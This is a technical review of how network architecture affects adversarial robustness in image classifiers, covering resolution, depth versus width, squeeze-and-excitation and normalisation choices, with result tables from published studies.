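Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same √n rule for networks with random weights. They also found that the dependence on image size persists after ordinary and robust training, but weakens with stronger regularisation. On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks do better on larger images, up to a point, although this dependence alone would lead us to expect them to do worse.

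### Training at higher resolution

Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with SiLU activations on images of 224, 299 and 380 pixels. Compared with 224 pixels, training at 299 raised robust accuracy under PGD-200 at 4/255 by 1.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Training at 380 raised them by 1.8 and 1.9 points, respectively. The 0.3-point difference in robust accuracy between 299 and 380 pixels could be chance.

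The runs at different resolutions did not use equal computation, because a convolutional network's computation grows with the area of the image. ResNet-50 needs about 1.8 times as much at 299 pixels as at 224, and 2.9 times as much at 380. The next table compares these runs with deeper networks from the same experiment and gives approximate operation counts.

| Network | Image side | Operations | Clean | PGD-200 |
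| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 4.1 billion | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 299 | 7.3 billion | 70.9% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 224 | 7.9 billion | 72.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 380 | 11.8 billion | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 224 | 11.5 billion | 73.9% | 46.0% |

For similar computation, making the network deeper adds about twice as much robust accuracy as enlarging the images. The same is roughly true with ReLU, where 380-pixel images added 3.9 points and using the deeper ResNet-152 added 6.4. However, larger images add no parameters, whereas ResNet-101 has nearly twice as many as ResNet-50.

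Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gain. A larger image lets the inner step find stronger perturbations to train on and lets the network learn better features. Stronger perturbations alone would probably have lowered clean accuracy, as they did when Xie and colleagues improved the attacker's gradients. Clean accuracy rose, so better features must explain at least part of the gain.

If these networks were also tested at their training resolution, as is usual, part of the gain may come from the larger test images rather than from the training. Testing the 224-pixel network on larger images would show how much of the gain comes from image size at test time.

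### Testing at higher resolution

Singh and colleagues ran that kind of test on their own networks, training at 224 pixels and varying only the test resolution, from 192 to 384 pixels. At every size they enlarged the photograph and kept the same central portion, so the network saw the same scene with more pixels. They used a fast version of APGD to find the best size for each network, then ran AutoAttack at that size.

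The table gives results at 4/255 for networks adversarially trained for 250 or 300 epochs. Each cell lists the figure at 224 pixels, then the figure at the best size.

| Network | Best size | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-T, patchify | 256 | 72.4% → 72.4% | 48.6% → 49.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 288 | 72.7% → 74.8% | 49.5% → 50.8% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, patchify | 288 | 69.0% → 71.2% | 44.2% → 46.4% |
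| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 288 | 70.2% → 72.3% | 45.9% → 48.1% |
| ViT-S, patchify | 256 | 69.2% → 69.9% | 44.0% → 44.2% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 288 | 72.5% → 73.7% | 48.1% → 49.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 256 | 76.3% → 76.6% | 54.7% → 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 256 | 75.9% → 76.9% | 56.1% → 57.3% |

Every network did best when tested at a higher resolution than it was trained on. The gain of 0.2 points for ViT-S with patches is too small to be meaningful, and choosing the best of several sizes may slightly inflate all the gains if the same test images were used to choose the size. But most of the gains are more than a point. Larger networks with only 50 epochs of adversarial training also did best at 256 pixels, with either kind of stem.

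One likely reason is that objects tend to look bigger in training than in a test at the same resolution, because training usually crops a random region of each photograph and enlarges it to 224 pixels. A dog 100 pixels wide in a 224-pixel test image is 129 pixels wide at 288, which may be closer to the size of dogs in the training images. This would help on unmodified images as well, and ordinary ImageNet networks also become more accurate at higher test resolution.

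Results at other perturbation budgets support this view. The next table is for ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained only at 4/255.

| Budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
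| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

Robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy is the share of correct answers that survive the attack. At 4/255, this share is 73.9% at 224 pixels and 73.6% at 288. The network therefore resists the attack about equally well at both sizes, and the gain in robust accuracy comes from classifying more unmodified images correctly.

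At 8/255, robust accuracy falls as resolution rises. The share of correctly classified images that survive the attack drops from 40.1% at 224 pixels to 38.4% at 288 and 36.1% at 320, which outweighs the gain in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy falls by only 0.6 points at 288 pixels, which could be chance, but by 2.5 points at 320. At 6/255, it does not fall until 320 pixels. Singh and colleagues conclude that at higher resolution, raising the budget strengthens the attack by more than the gain in clean accuracy can offset. A larger input therefore does give the attacker more room, as predicted, but another effect hides this at the usual budget of 4/255.

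Raising the test resolution also increases computation, for a convolutional network by 31% at 256 pixels and 65% at 288, relative to 224. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem needs about 7.6 billion operations at 288 pixels and reaches 50.8%. ConvNeXt-S with the same kind of stem needs 8.8 billion at 224 pixels and reaches 52.4%, after only 50 epochs of adversarial training instead of 300. The gap is smaller for the transformers. ViT-S at 288 pixels and ViT-M at 224 both need between 8 and 9 billion operations, and they score 49.3% and 48.8%, though ViT-M also trained for only 50 epochs.

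### Scaling an ℓ2 budget

An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 sets the same limit on each colour value at every resolution. An ℓ2 budget covers the whole image, so a fixed budget makes the attack weaker as the image grows. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 2 evenly can change each colour value by 1.3/255 at 224 pixels but only by 0.8/255 at 384. A network could therefore seem to gain ℓ2 robustness at higher resolution simply because the attacker can change each pixel less.

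A fairer rule follows from enlarging the perturbation together with the image. If each side grows by a factor r, every colour value turns into about r² copies. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays the same, its ℓ2 norm grows by r, and its ℓ1 norm grows by r². To allow the same visible pattern at both sizes, an ℓp budget therefore has to grow as

$$\epsilon_p' = \epsilon_p\, r^{2/p}$$

From 224 to 288 pixels, r is 1.29. An ℓ2 budget of 2 becomes 2.57, and an ℓ1 budget of 75 becomes 124.

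Singh and colleagues scaled their ℓ2 budget this way and tested on 1,000 images with the fast version of APGD. The gains from higher resolution almost disappeared, and the networks with convolutional stems kept nearly the same ℓ2 robustness even on much larger images. This fits the ℓ∞ results only loosely, since better clean accuracy should have helped against both attacks.

They also point out an objection to the rule. A larger ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate more change in a few places, so the scaled attack may be stronger than the original. With a budget of 2, the attacker can move four colour values from 0 to 1, and with a budget of 2.57, between six and seven. These are the same share of all the values in the image, so the objection matters only if a given number of extreme pixels does equal damage at any resolution. That may be true of a network with small filters in its first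 layer, where one extreme pixel affects the same number of positions however large the image is.

The same conversion helps compare budgets across datasets. Wu and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on 32-pixel CIFAR images, which corresponds to 3.5 at 224 pixels. Debenedetti and colleagues trained some ImageNet networks against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3, close to that value. Singh and colleagues tested robustness to unseen norms with a much smaller ℓ2 budget of 2, equivalent to about 0.29 on CIFAR.

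### Which settings to use

For a ViT on ImageNet, 16-pixel patches at 224-pixel resolution are still the sensible starting point. Nobody has shown that smaller patches make the model more robust, and a larger network is a safer use of the same computation.

Exploring test resolution takes much less compute because it needs no new training. At budgets up to 4/255, 256 pixels is a good first try, and 288 is worth testing on smaller networks with convolutional stems. At 8/255, going above 224 pixels helps little, and going above 256 can hurt. The resolution should be chosen using images that are not in the final test set. The attack has to run at the resolution the network will use, because perturbations computed at 224 pixels and then enlarged would miss the finer patterns that a larger image makes possible.

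Training at higher resolution makes most sense when the number of parameters can't grow. Otherwise, the results of Xie and colleagues suggest that adding layers is a better use of the computation.

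## Dividing a parameter budget between depth and width

A designer can enlarge a network by adding blocks (depth) or by adding channels to each block (width). On ImageNet, larger networks are consistently more robust. At a given number of parameters, most of the evidence favours networks that are deeper and narrower than ResNet-50 and have a small last stage.

### Larger networks

Xie and colleagues made a ResNet-50 with SiLU activations deeper and, separately, wider. ResNet-152, which is three times as deep, gained 3.7 percentage points of accuracy under PGD-200 at 4/255. A ResNeXt-50 with four times as many channels in its 3×3 convolutions gained 2.8 points. ResNeXt splits these convolutions into 32 groups that each combine only their own channels, so extra width adds fewer parameters than in a ResNet.

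ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters and the ResNeXt has 48 million. ResNet-101, with 45 million, is a closer match to the ResNeXt. It gained 3.2 points, and its 0.4-point lead over the ResNeXt could be due to chance. A ResNeXt-50 with twice the channels gained only 0.2 points, but it has no more parameters than ResNet-50.

Depth has a clearer advantage over width when the convolutions have no groups. Peng and colleagues measured 30.4% accuracy under PGD-10 for a ResNet-50 with ReLU and single-step adversarial training. Doubling the width of its 3×3 convolutions raised accuracy to 34.1% with 69 million parameters, while ResNet-152 reached 35.9% with 60 million. When training used several attack steps, ResNet-101 scored 39.8% under AutoAttack. The double-width ResNet-50, which another team trained with the same settings, scored 38.1% with about 50% more parameters than ResNet-101.

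The ConvNeXt results of Singh and colleagues also suggest that adding depth improves robustness more than adding width. ConvNeXt-S has the same widths as ConvNeXt-T but 27 blocks in its third stage instead of 9. With patchify stems and 50 epochs of training, the extra blocks added 5.8 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-B keeps the 27 blocks and widens every stage by a third, which added only 2.0 points for a similar relative increase in parameters. Diminishing returns probably explain part of the difference, since the widening started from a larger network.

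### The width-depth ratio

To compare shapes at a fixed size, Peng and colleagues defined the width-depth ratio. For a network with n stages, in which stage i has Dᵢ blocks and Wᵢ channels in its 3×3 convolutions, the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

The sum leaves out the last stage because earlier work on CIFAR-10 had found that shrinking that stage can make a network more robust. The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 3, 4 and 6 blocks and widths of 64, 128 and 256, which gives

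$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{64}{3}+\frac{128}{4}+\frac{256}{6}\right)=\frac{21.3+32.0+42.7}{3}=32$$

Peng and colleagues' redesigned ResNet-50 has 5, 8 and 13 blocks and widths of 36, 72 and 140:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{36}{5}+\frac{72}{8}+\frac{140}{13}\right)=\frac{7.2+9.0+10.8}{3}=9.0$$

This is inside their recommended range of 7.5 to 13.5, which they found by random sampling. They drew networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels, aiming for roughly the size of ResNet-50. They trained each network with the single-step method and tested it against PGD-10 with perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Accuracy tended to fall as the ratio rose. They took the most accurate tenth of the networks at each perturbation budget and kept the ratios common to all three groups.

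Networks inside the range had lower error rates than those outside it. But this comparison seems to use the same networks that defined the range, which makes the range look better than it would on new networks.

The redesign raised ResNet-50's PGD-10 accuracy at 4/255 from 30.6% to 33.9% and its clean accuracy from 56.1% to 57.9%, with almost no change in the number of parameters. The 3.3-point gain in PGD-10 accuracy is far larger than the variation between runs.

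Networks with a width-to-depth ratio near zero, which have many very narrow blocks, trained unstably and were less robust. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues had found that making networks of a fixed size deeper and narrower improved robustness until catastrophic overfitting set in. Close to that point, the deeper of their two best networks was 0.1 points more accurate against perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255 but 0.5 points less accurate at 8/255, which they took as a sign of unstable training.

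The ratios of 32 and 9.0 count channels differently. The redesigned network splits each 3×3 convolution into two groups, and the widths of 36, 72 and 140 appear to be the channels in one group. If they were the full widths, the network would have only about 8 million parameters instead of 26 million. Counting all the channels gives a ratio of 18, which is well below ResNet-50's 32 but outside the recommended range. The range is therefore only a rough guide for networks without groups.

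### Moving blocks out of the last stage

Changing depth alone can achieve most of the gain. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues kept the widths of ResNet-50 and changed its number of blocks per stage from 3, 4, 6, 3 to 5, 8, 13, 1. PGD-10 accuracy rose from 30.4% to 33.3%.

Moving blocks from the last stage to earlier stages hardly changes the number of parameters because blocks in the last stage are so large. A ResNet-50 block whose 3×3 convolution has W channels contains about 17W² weights, with 9W² in the 3×3 convolution and 4W² in each of two 1×1 convolutions. In the last stage, where W is 512, each block has about 4.5 million weights. Removing two of these blocks frees 8.9 million weights, and adding two blocks to the first stage, four to the second and seven to the third uses 9.1 million.

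Going from 16 blocks to 27 adds 2.4 billion operations to ResNet-50's 4.1 billion, an increase of nearly 60%. A block needs about 0.22 billion operations in any stage, because blocks in each successive stage have four times as many weights but apply them at a quarter as many positions.

ResNet-101 reached 33.9% in the same set-up with 7.9 billion operations. Linear interpolation between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 gives about 32.6% for a network with 6.5 billion operations. By this rough estimate, the new distribution of blocks gains only about 0.7 points at equal computation. The new distribution is most useful when the number of parameters is limited.

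Peng and colleagues sampled 36 networks with ResNet-50's widths to find how best to distribute blocks across stages. Networks with three and four stages were about equally robust, but those with three needed much more computation. Networks with five stages did worse, and the only six-stage network tested did much worse. Among four-stage networks, the best had more blocks in each successive stage up to the third and very few in the fourth.

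Whether adding depth or width helped more also depended on the network's size. Starting from a 26-million-parameter network that included their other improvements, Peng and colleagues reached 42.1% accuracy under PGD-10 by deepening it to 46 million parameters, and 41.4% by widening it. They then widened the deeper network to 104 million parameters and reached 43.8%, while two deeper alternatives of that size scored 43.1% and 42.9%. The width-depth ratio fits this pattern, since deepening had lowered it to 7.6, at the bottom of the recommended range, and widening raised it to 11.6.

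### The last stage and the Lipschitz argument

The idea of shrinking the last stage comes from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. They started from WRN-34-10, a wide ResNet with three stages of five blocks each, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps at 8/255. They then tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, 125 networks in all. The five most robust under PGD-20 all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the parameters of the original, which ranked 45th.

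Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its original width also raised accuracy under PGD-20, from about 52% to 55%, and left 17 million parameters. But removing the stage altogether lowered accuracy by 2 points.

Huang, Wang and colleagues explained the result with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A small L means that a small perturbation cannot change the output much. For a fully connected network whose weights in layer j are random with standard deviation σⱼ, they prove that the expected constant is at most

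$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

where hⱼ is the number of units in layer j. If every layer has h units, each factor is 2σ√h. With σ fixed, making the network four times as wide doubles every factor, and each added layer contributes another factor.

The argument has several weaknesses. Common initialisation schemes set σ to √(2/h), which makes each factor 2√2 at any width. The bound then grows with depth but not with width, yet deeper networks have generally been more robust on ImageNet. The bound is also only an upper limit, and it applies to random weights rather than adversarially trained ones.

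Huang, Wang and colleagues used PGD-20 to estimate how much a trained network's output can change relative to the size of the perturbation. Shrinking the last stage reduced this sensitivity and made predictions more stable. Narrowing the first stage made its own blocks less sensitive but not the whole network. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but did not improve robust accuracy. Low sensitivity is therefore not enough, because the network also needs the capacity to classify images correctly. They conjecture that the last stage has the most direct effect because it is closest to the output.

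The final network, WRN-34-R, combines a narrow last stage with wider early stages. It beat WRN-34-12, a standard network of similar size, by 2.3 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, which penalises changes in the output under attack, the lead under AutoAttack was 1.6 points. WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion operations per image, about twice as many as WRN-34-12, because its wider early stages work on larger grids, so some of its gain may come from the extra computation. This doesn't apply to the 17-million-parameter network, which needs less computation than the original.

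### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) splits robust accuracy into two parts. A network resists an attack on an image only if it classifies the unmodified image correctly and the attack cannot change the predicted label. Perturbation stability is the paper's term for the share of images whose predicted label the attack cannot change, whether or not that label is correct.

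The 34-layer wide ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, with different values of λ, the strength of its penalty. The table compares networks with 5 and 10 times the basic number of channels under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| λ | Robust accuracy, 5× | Robust accuracy, 10× | Stability, 5× | Stability, 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 54.5% | 54.2% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
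| 12 | 55.6% | 56.0% | 72.0% | 70.2% |
| 18 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 73.8% | 72.0% |

At λ = 6, the usual setting, doubling the width did not improve robust accuracy. The wider network classified slightly more clean images correctly, but its predictions were less stable. It became more robust than the narrower network once λ was large enough. The best λ was 9 for the basic width, 12 for the 5× network and 18 for the 10× network. Ordinary adversarial training showed the same pattern when Wu, Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the increase in loss that the attack causes.

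They also offer a theoretical reason. For very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, they derive an upper bound on the loss gradient that grows with the square root of the width. Measured gradients were also larger in wider networks during training.

People usually tune λ on a small network and reuse the value on a wide one, because tuning the wide network directly takes a lot of computation. Wu, Chen and colleagues instead adjusted λ during training so that the ratio between the clean loss and the increase in loss under attack matched that of a well-tuned thin network. For the 10× network, this reached the same robust accuracy as a search over six values of λ, in 50 GPU-hours instead of 192.

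These results make it harder to interpret comparisons that train every shape with the same recipe, including the random sampling by Peng and colleagues. Some of the wide networks in their sample might have done better with stronger regularisation. Nobody seems to have tuned regularisation strength separately for each shape on ImageNet, so the size of this effect there is unknown.

### Where the studies disagree

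Huang, Lu and colleagues also found that deep, narrow networks are more robust, this time at equal computation. They measured width by the widening factor, which multiplies a basic width of 16, 32 or 64 channels depending on the stage. They added the number of blocks to the sum of the stages' widening factors and varied the blocks' share of this total. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose until this share reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. WRN-28-10, a common choice, has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its share is only 0.29.

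The 7:3 ratio depends on the unit of width, so a designer can't apply it directly to ResNet-50 but can convert it into a width-depth ratio. The smallest network that Huang, Lu and colleagues built with their rule has 14 blocks in each of its first two stages, with 80 and 224 channels. Its width-depth ratio is 10.9, inside the range that Peng and colleagues recommend, so the two groups arrived at similar shapes on different datasets. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained with ten attack steps, so the decline in performance of very deep, narrow networks is probably not just a side effect of single-step training.

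Huang, Wang and colleagues had failed to find a rule for setting depth and width together. They combined their five best depth settings with their five best width settings, and none of the 25 networks beat the one in which only the last stage was narrower. They then built WRN-34-R, which has a width-depth ratio of 96, higher than that of the standard network it replaced. The small network with a ratio of 10.9 was about as robust with a quarter of the parameters. They therefore seem to have failed earlier because they combined settings that were each best separately, instead of trading depth against width within a fixed budget.

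Huang, Lu and colleagues report that *AdvRush* (Mok and colleagues, 2021), which designed networks by automatic search, found no clear relation between a network's depth or width and its robustness. Their own experiments help reconcile this with the other results. They trained 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths, and neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. But networks with equal computation differed widely in robust accuracy, depending on how they divided their blocks and channels among the stages.

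Network size probably predicts robustness better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet is harder to overfit. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and a large network can overfit them. ImageNet is much larger, and a network the size of ResNet-50 still has a high training loss on it.

Two findings about where to put the blocks seem to conflict because they come from networks with different numbers of stages. For three-stage networks on CIFAR-10, Huang, Lu and colleagues recommend dividing the blocks 2:2:1, which puts most of them in the first two stages. The best four-stage network on ImageNet had half of its blocks in the third stage. Both have a shallow last stage, so a designer moving from three stages to four should keep the last stage shallow rather than move blocks as early as possible.

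### Vision transformers

The width-depth ratio doesn't apply to a ViT. The ratio is averaged over every stage except the last, and a ViT has only one stage, in which all blocks have the same width.

The available comparisons mostly change width. XCiT-S12, M12 and L12 all have 12 blocks, with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters, and Peng and colleagues list their robust accuracies under AutoAttack as 41.8%, 45.2% and 47.6%. ViT-S, ViT-M and ViT-B also have 12 blocks, with 384, 512 and 768 channels, and robust accuracy rose with each increase in width in Singh and colleagues' runs. Extra width clearly helps at a fixed depth, but these results can't show whether using the same parameters for extra blocks would help more.

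The 2025 CIFAR-10 experiments by Wu, Song and colleagues changed depth and width together. ViT-L has 24 blocks and 1,024 channels, and ViT-B has 12 blocks and 768 channels. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-L was 0.9 points more robust than ViT-B, with roughly 3.5 times as many parameters.

Comparing depths and widths at a fixed parameter count would be easier in a ViT than in a ResNet, because computation would change less. A transformer block with D channels has about 12D² weights, so 24 blocks with 272 channels have nearly as many as ViT-S's 12 blocks with 384. Computation would rise by only about 3%, because every block processes the same number of tokens. In ResNet-50, moving blocks between stages at a fixed parameter count raised computation by nearly 60%. Until someone runs this ViT comparison with adversarial training, the standard 12 blocks are a reasonable default for ViT-S and ViT-B, since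 nearly all published robust models of these sizes use them.

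## Choosing the parts of the block: channel attention, normalisation and kernel size

After choosing the number and width of a network's blocks, a designer still has to choose what goes inside each block. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the best-supported addition is squeeze-and-excitation, a small unit that reweights the block's channels. Several other changes that improve ordinary ImageNet networks do little for robustness.

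### How squeeze-and-excitation works

A convolution applies the same filters to every image. Hu and colleagues introduced squeeze-and-excitation in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017). It scales each channel by an amount that depends on the image's content. The notation below follows *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024), a paper on recognising objects in radar images. The unit's input, U, is a grid of H×W positions with C channels.

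1. The squeeze step averages each channel over all positions, which leaves C numbers:
$$z_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}U_{i,j,c}$$
2. The excitation step passes these numbers through a small bottleneck. One linear layer reduces them to C/r numbers, ReLU follows, and a second linear layer expands them to C again. The logistic function σ then maps each to a value between 0 and 1:
$$s=\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big)$$
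3. The last step multiplies every value in channel c by s_c.

The reduction ratio r sets how narrow the bottleneck is. The two layers have 2C²/r weights, which for C = 256 channels is 8,192 at r = 16 and 32,768 at r = 4. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on r in ordinary training, and they chose 16 as a compromise between accuracy and size.

### A loss on CIFAR-10 and a gain on ImageNet

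Huang, Lu and colleagues added the unit to a network with 265 million parameters and trained it on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. At r = 16, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 57.5% to 56.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. PGD-20 accuracy also fell slightly at the three other positions they tried in the block. The PGD-20 losses are small, but the largest is about three times the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.2 points.

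They suspected that the unit suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly, so they added a skip connection around it. The factor for each channel then becomes 1 + s_c, which lies between 1 and 2, so the unit can no longer reduce a channel to almost zero and can at most double one channel relative to another. This version reached 57.9%, slightly better than using no unit, and the result barely changed at r = 32 or 64.

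On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found that the plain unit, without a skip connection, raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 from 30.6% to 32.6% and its clean accuracy by 1.8 points. They had used a reduction ratio of r = 4 and suspected that the choice of ratio explained the conflict, so they varied it on CIFAR-10 in WRN-22-10, a wide ResNet with 27 million parameters.

| Reduction ratio | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
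| --- | --- | --- |
| No unit | 83.8% | 48.4% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 86.8% | 49.1% |
| 8 | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| 16 | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 83.6% | 48.2% |
| 64 | 82.9% | 47.4% |

Narrow bottlenecks seem to reduce robustness. At r = 64 the network is a point less robust than the one without the unit, even though it has more parameters. But the ratio can explain only part of the conflict between the two studies, because at r = 16 robustness rose by half a point here and fell by half a point in the other study. The network of Huang, Lu and colleagues was ten times as large and had a different block and training loss, and any of these differences could explain the rest.

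The ImageNet network may also have had a wider bottleneck than "r = 4" suggests. The unit follows the 3×3 convolution, and a bottleneck a quarter as wide as that convolution's output would add about 0.6 million parameters to ResNet-50. *RobArch* reports an increase of 2.17 million, which matches a bottleneck a quarter as wide as the block's input. The input usually has four times as many channels as the 3×3 convolution, so in 12 of the 16 blocks the bottleneck would be as wide as the convolution's output, and r in the formula above would be 1. Anyone copying the setting should check which width their program divides by r.

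The extra parameters don't explain the ImageNet gain. When Peng and colleagues narrowed a redesigned ResNet-50 to offset the parameters added by the unit, robust accuracy still rose by 1.5 points. The RegNet family of convolutional networks has X and Y versions, and only the Y versions contain the unit. With about 40 million parameters each, RegNetY scored 40.2% and RegNetX 36.9% after the same single-step training, although the two also differ somewhat in depth and width.

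The unit has its own ReLU. In *RobArch*, replacing that ReLU with SiLU added a further point in an otherwise unchanged ResNet-50. But in a network whose blocks already used SiLU, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 39.5% to 38.2%. If the blocks use SiLU, as advised earlier, ReLU is therefore the better choice inside the unit.

### Why batch normalisation is awkward

Batch normalisation standardises each channel with the mean and variance of the current batch during training, and with running averages of both at test time. This works well if all the images come from a similar distribution, but perturbed images produce different statistics from clean ones.

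Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 0.5 and variance 2 on perturbed ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1.25. After normalisation, the clean images have mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.8, and the perturbed ones have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1.13. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the next layer is supposed to receive.

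*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) provides evidence that this matters. Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a 30-step attack at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested it with a 2,000-step attack. Training on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images gave 20.9% robust accuracy, and removing the clean images raised it to 39.2%. These figures look high for such a large budget because each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any wrong class.

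To test whether the clean images or the shared statistics had reduced accuracy, they returned the clean images to the training data and gave each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers, while still sharing all the convolutions. The network reached 38.3% robust accuracy with the layers for perturbed images and 79.3% clean accuracy with the layers for clean images, the latter about the same as a network trained only on clean images. Sharing the statistics had therefore caused nearly all the loss of accuracy.

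Separate batch normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images are of limited practical use, because nobody can tell the network at test time which kind of image it has been given. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) drops batch normalisation and uses a version of ResNet-50 that standardises its weights instead of its activations. Trained on clean and perturbed images with a budget of 8/255, this network reached 74.1% clean accuracy and 23.6% under PGD, compared with 59.3% and 13.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same mixture.

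Most of the ImageNet networks in the earlier comparisons trained only on perturbed images, so they avoid the mixture. At test time, however, clean photographs pass through layers whose running averages come from perturbed ones. This mismatch may reduce clean accuracy somewhat, though probably less at 4/255 than at 16/255. Even when all the training images are perturbed, the layers use batch statistics in training and running averages in testing. When Xie and Yuille made the layers behave the same way in both, robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2%.

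*On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that updating only the batch normalisation statistics of an ordinary network, by passing adversarial examples through it, did not make it robust. Training the normalisation layers' gains and offsets on such examples lowered the error under attack from 99.8% to 85.3%, so most of the robustness has to come from the other weights.

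### Layer normalisation and other replacements

Layer normalisation, the default in ConvNeXt and ViT, computes its mean and variance from one image at a time, so it has no batch statistics to mix and works the same way in training and testing. When Croce and Hein switched a partly converted ResNet-50 from batch to layer normalisation, ℓ∞ robust accuracy rose from 31.5% to 34.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 2 points. With 1,000 test images, a gain of this size is probably real but not certain.

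Instance normalisation avoids batch statistics by using a single image at a time, but it is a poor replacement for batch normalisation. It normalises each channel separately, which removes much of the information about how strongly the channel responded. In the *RobArch* experiments, switching ResNet-50 to instance normalisation reduced PGD-10 accuracy from 30.4% to 8.5%. Huang, Lu and colleagues found batch normalisation the best choice overall on small images. On Tiny-ImageNet, it scored 16.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 8.2% for instance normalisation.

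Peng and colleagues also tried removing some of the three batch normalisation layers in each ResNet-50 block. Removing the first layer raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points, and removing the last lowered it by 0.8. In their finished network, removing the first added only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. For a ResNet trained only on perturbed images, there is little reason to change the normalisation.

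### Converting ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

Croce and Hein changed ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T one step at a time, using the same short adversarial training and 1,000 test images as in their stem comparison. They initialised each version with weights from ordinary training. In the table, each row beginning with a plus sign also includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
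| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% | 60.7% |
| ResNet-50 with patchify stem, GELU and depthwise convolutions | 35.0% | 38.2% | 64.6% |
| + 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks per stage | 35.5% | 39.3% | 66.3% |
| + inverted bottleneck | 33.3% | 28.9% | 66.0% |
| + fewer activations and normalisation layers | 31.5% | 37.0% | 64.6% |
| + layer normalisation | 34.0% | 39.2% | 62.6% |
| + separate downsampling layers | 34.4% | 37.7% | 64.1% |
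| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5% | 36.7% | 65.2% |
| Complete ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% | 65.2% |

The first three changes bring most of the improvement, nearly all of it from the stem and GELU. The later changes together add only 2.9 points on ℓ∞ and lose 8.7 on ℓ2. In the 100-epoch runs, ConvNeXt-T was likewise slightly ahead of the ResNet-50 with the first three changes on ℓ∞ but 3.7 points behind it on ℓ2. A designer who cares about unseen norms could reasonably stop after the first three.

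Layer Scale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learnable factor, seems to cause much of the drop in ℓ2 accuracy. Removing it from ConvNeXt-T raised ℓ2 accuracy by 7.2 points. It also lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.4 points, but that decrease could be due to chance.

Depthwise convolutions are the clearest example of a change that improves clean accuracy but does little for robustness. A depthwise 3×3 convolution has 9 weights per channel, whereas an ordinary one with C channels has 9C, so Croce and Hein made the network 1.5 times as wide to keep its size roughly constant. With no other changes, this raised clean accuracy by 2.3 points in both ordinary and adversarial training, but ℓ∞ accuracy by only 0.4. *RobArch* also reported no gain in robustness from depthwise convolutions at equal size. Splitting the convolution into just two groups of channels worked better, adding 1.7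 points.

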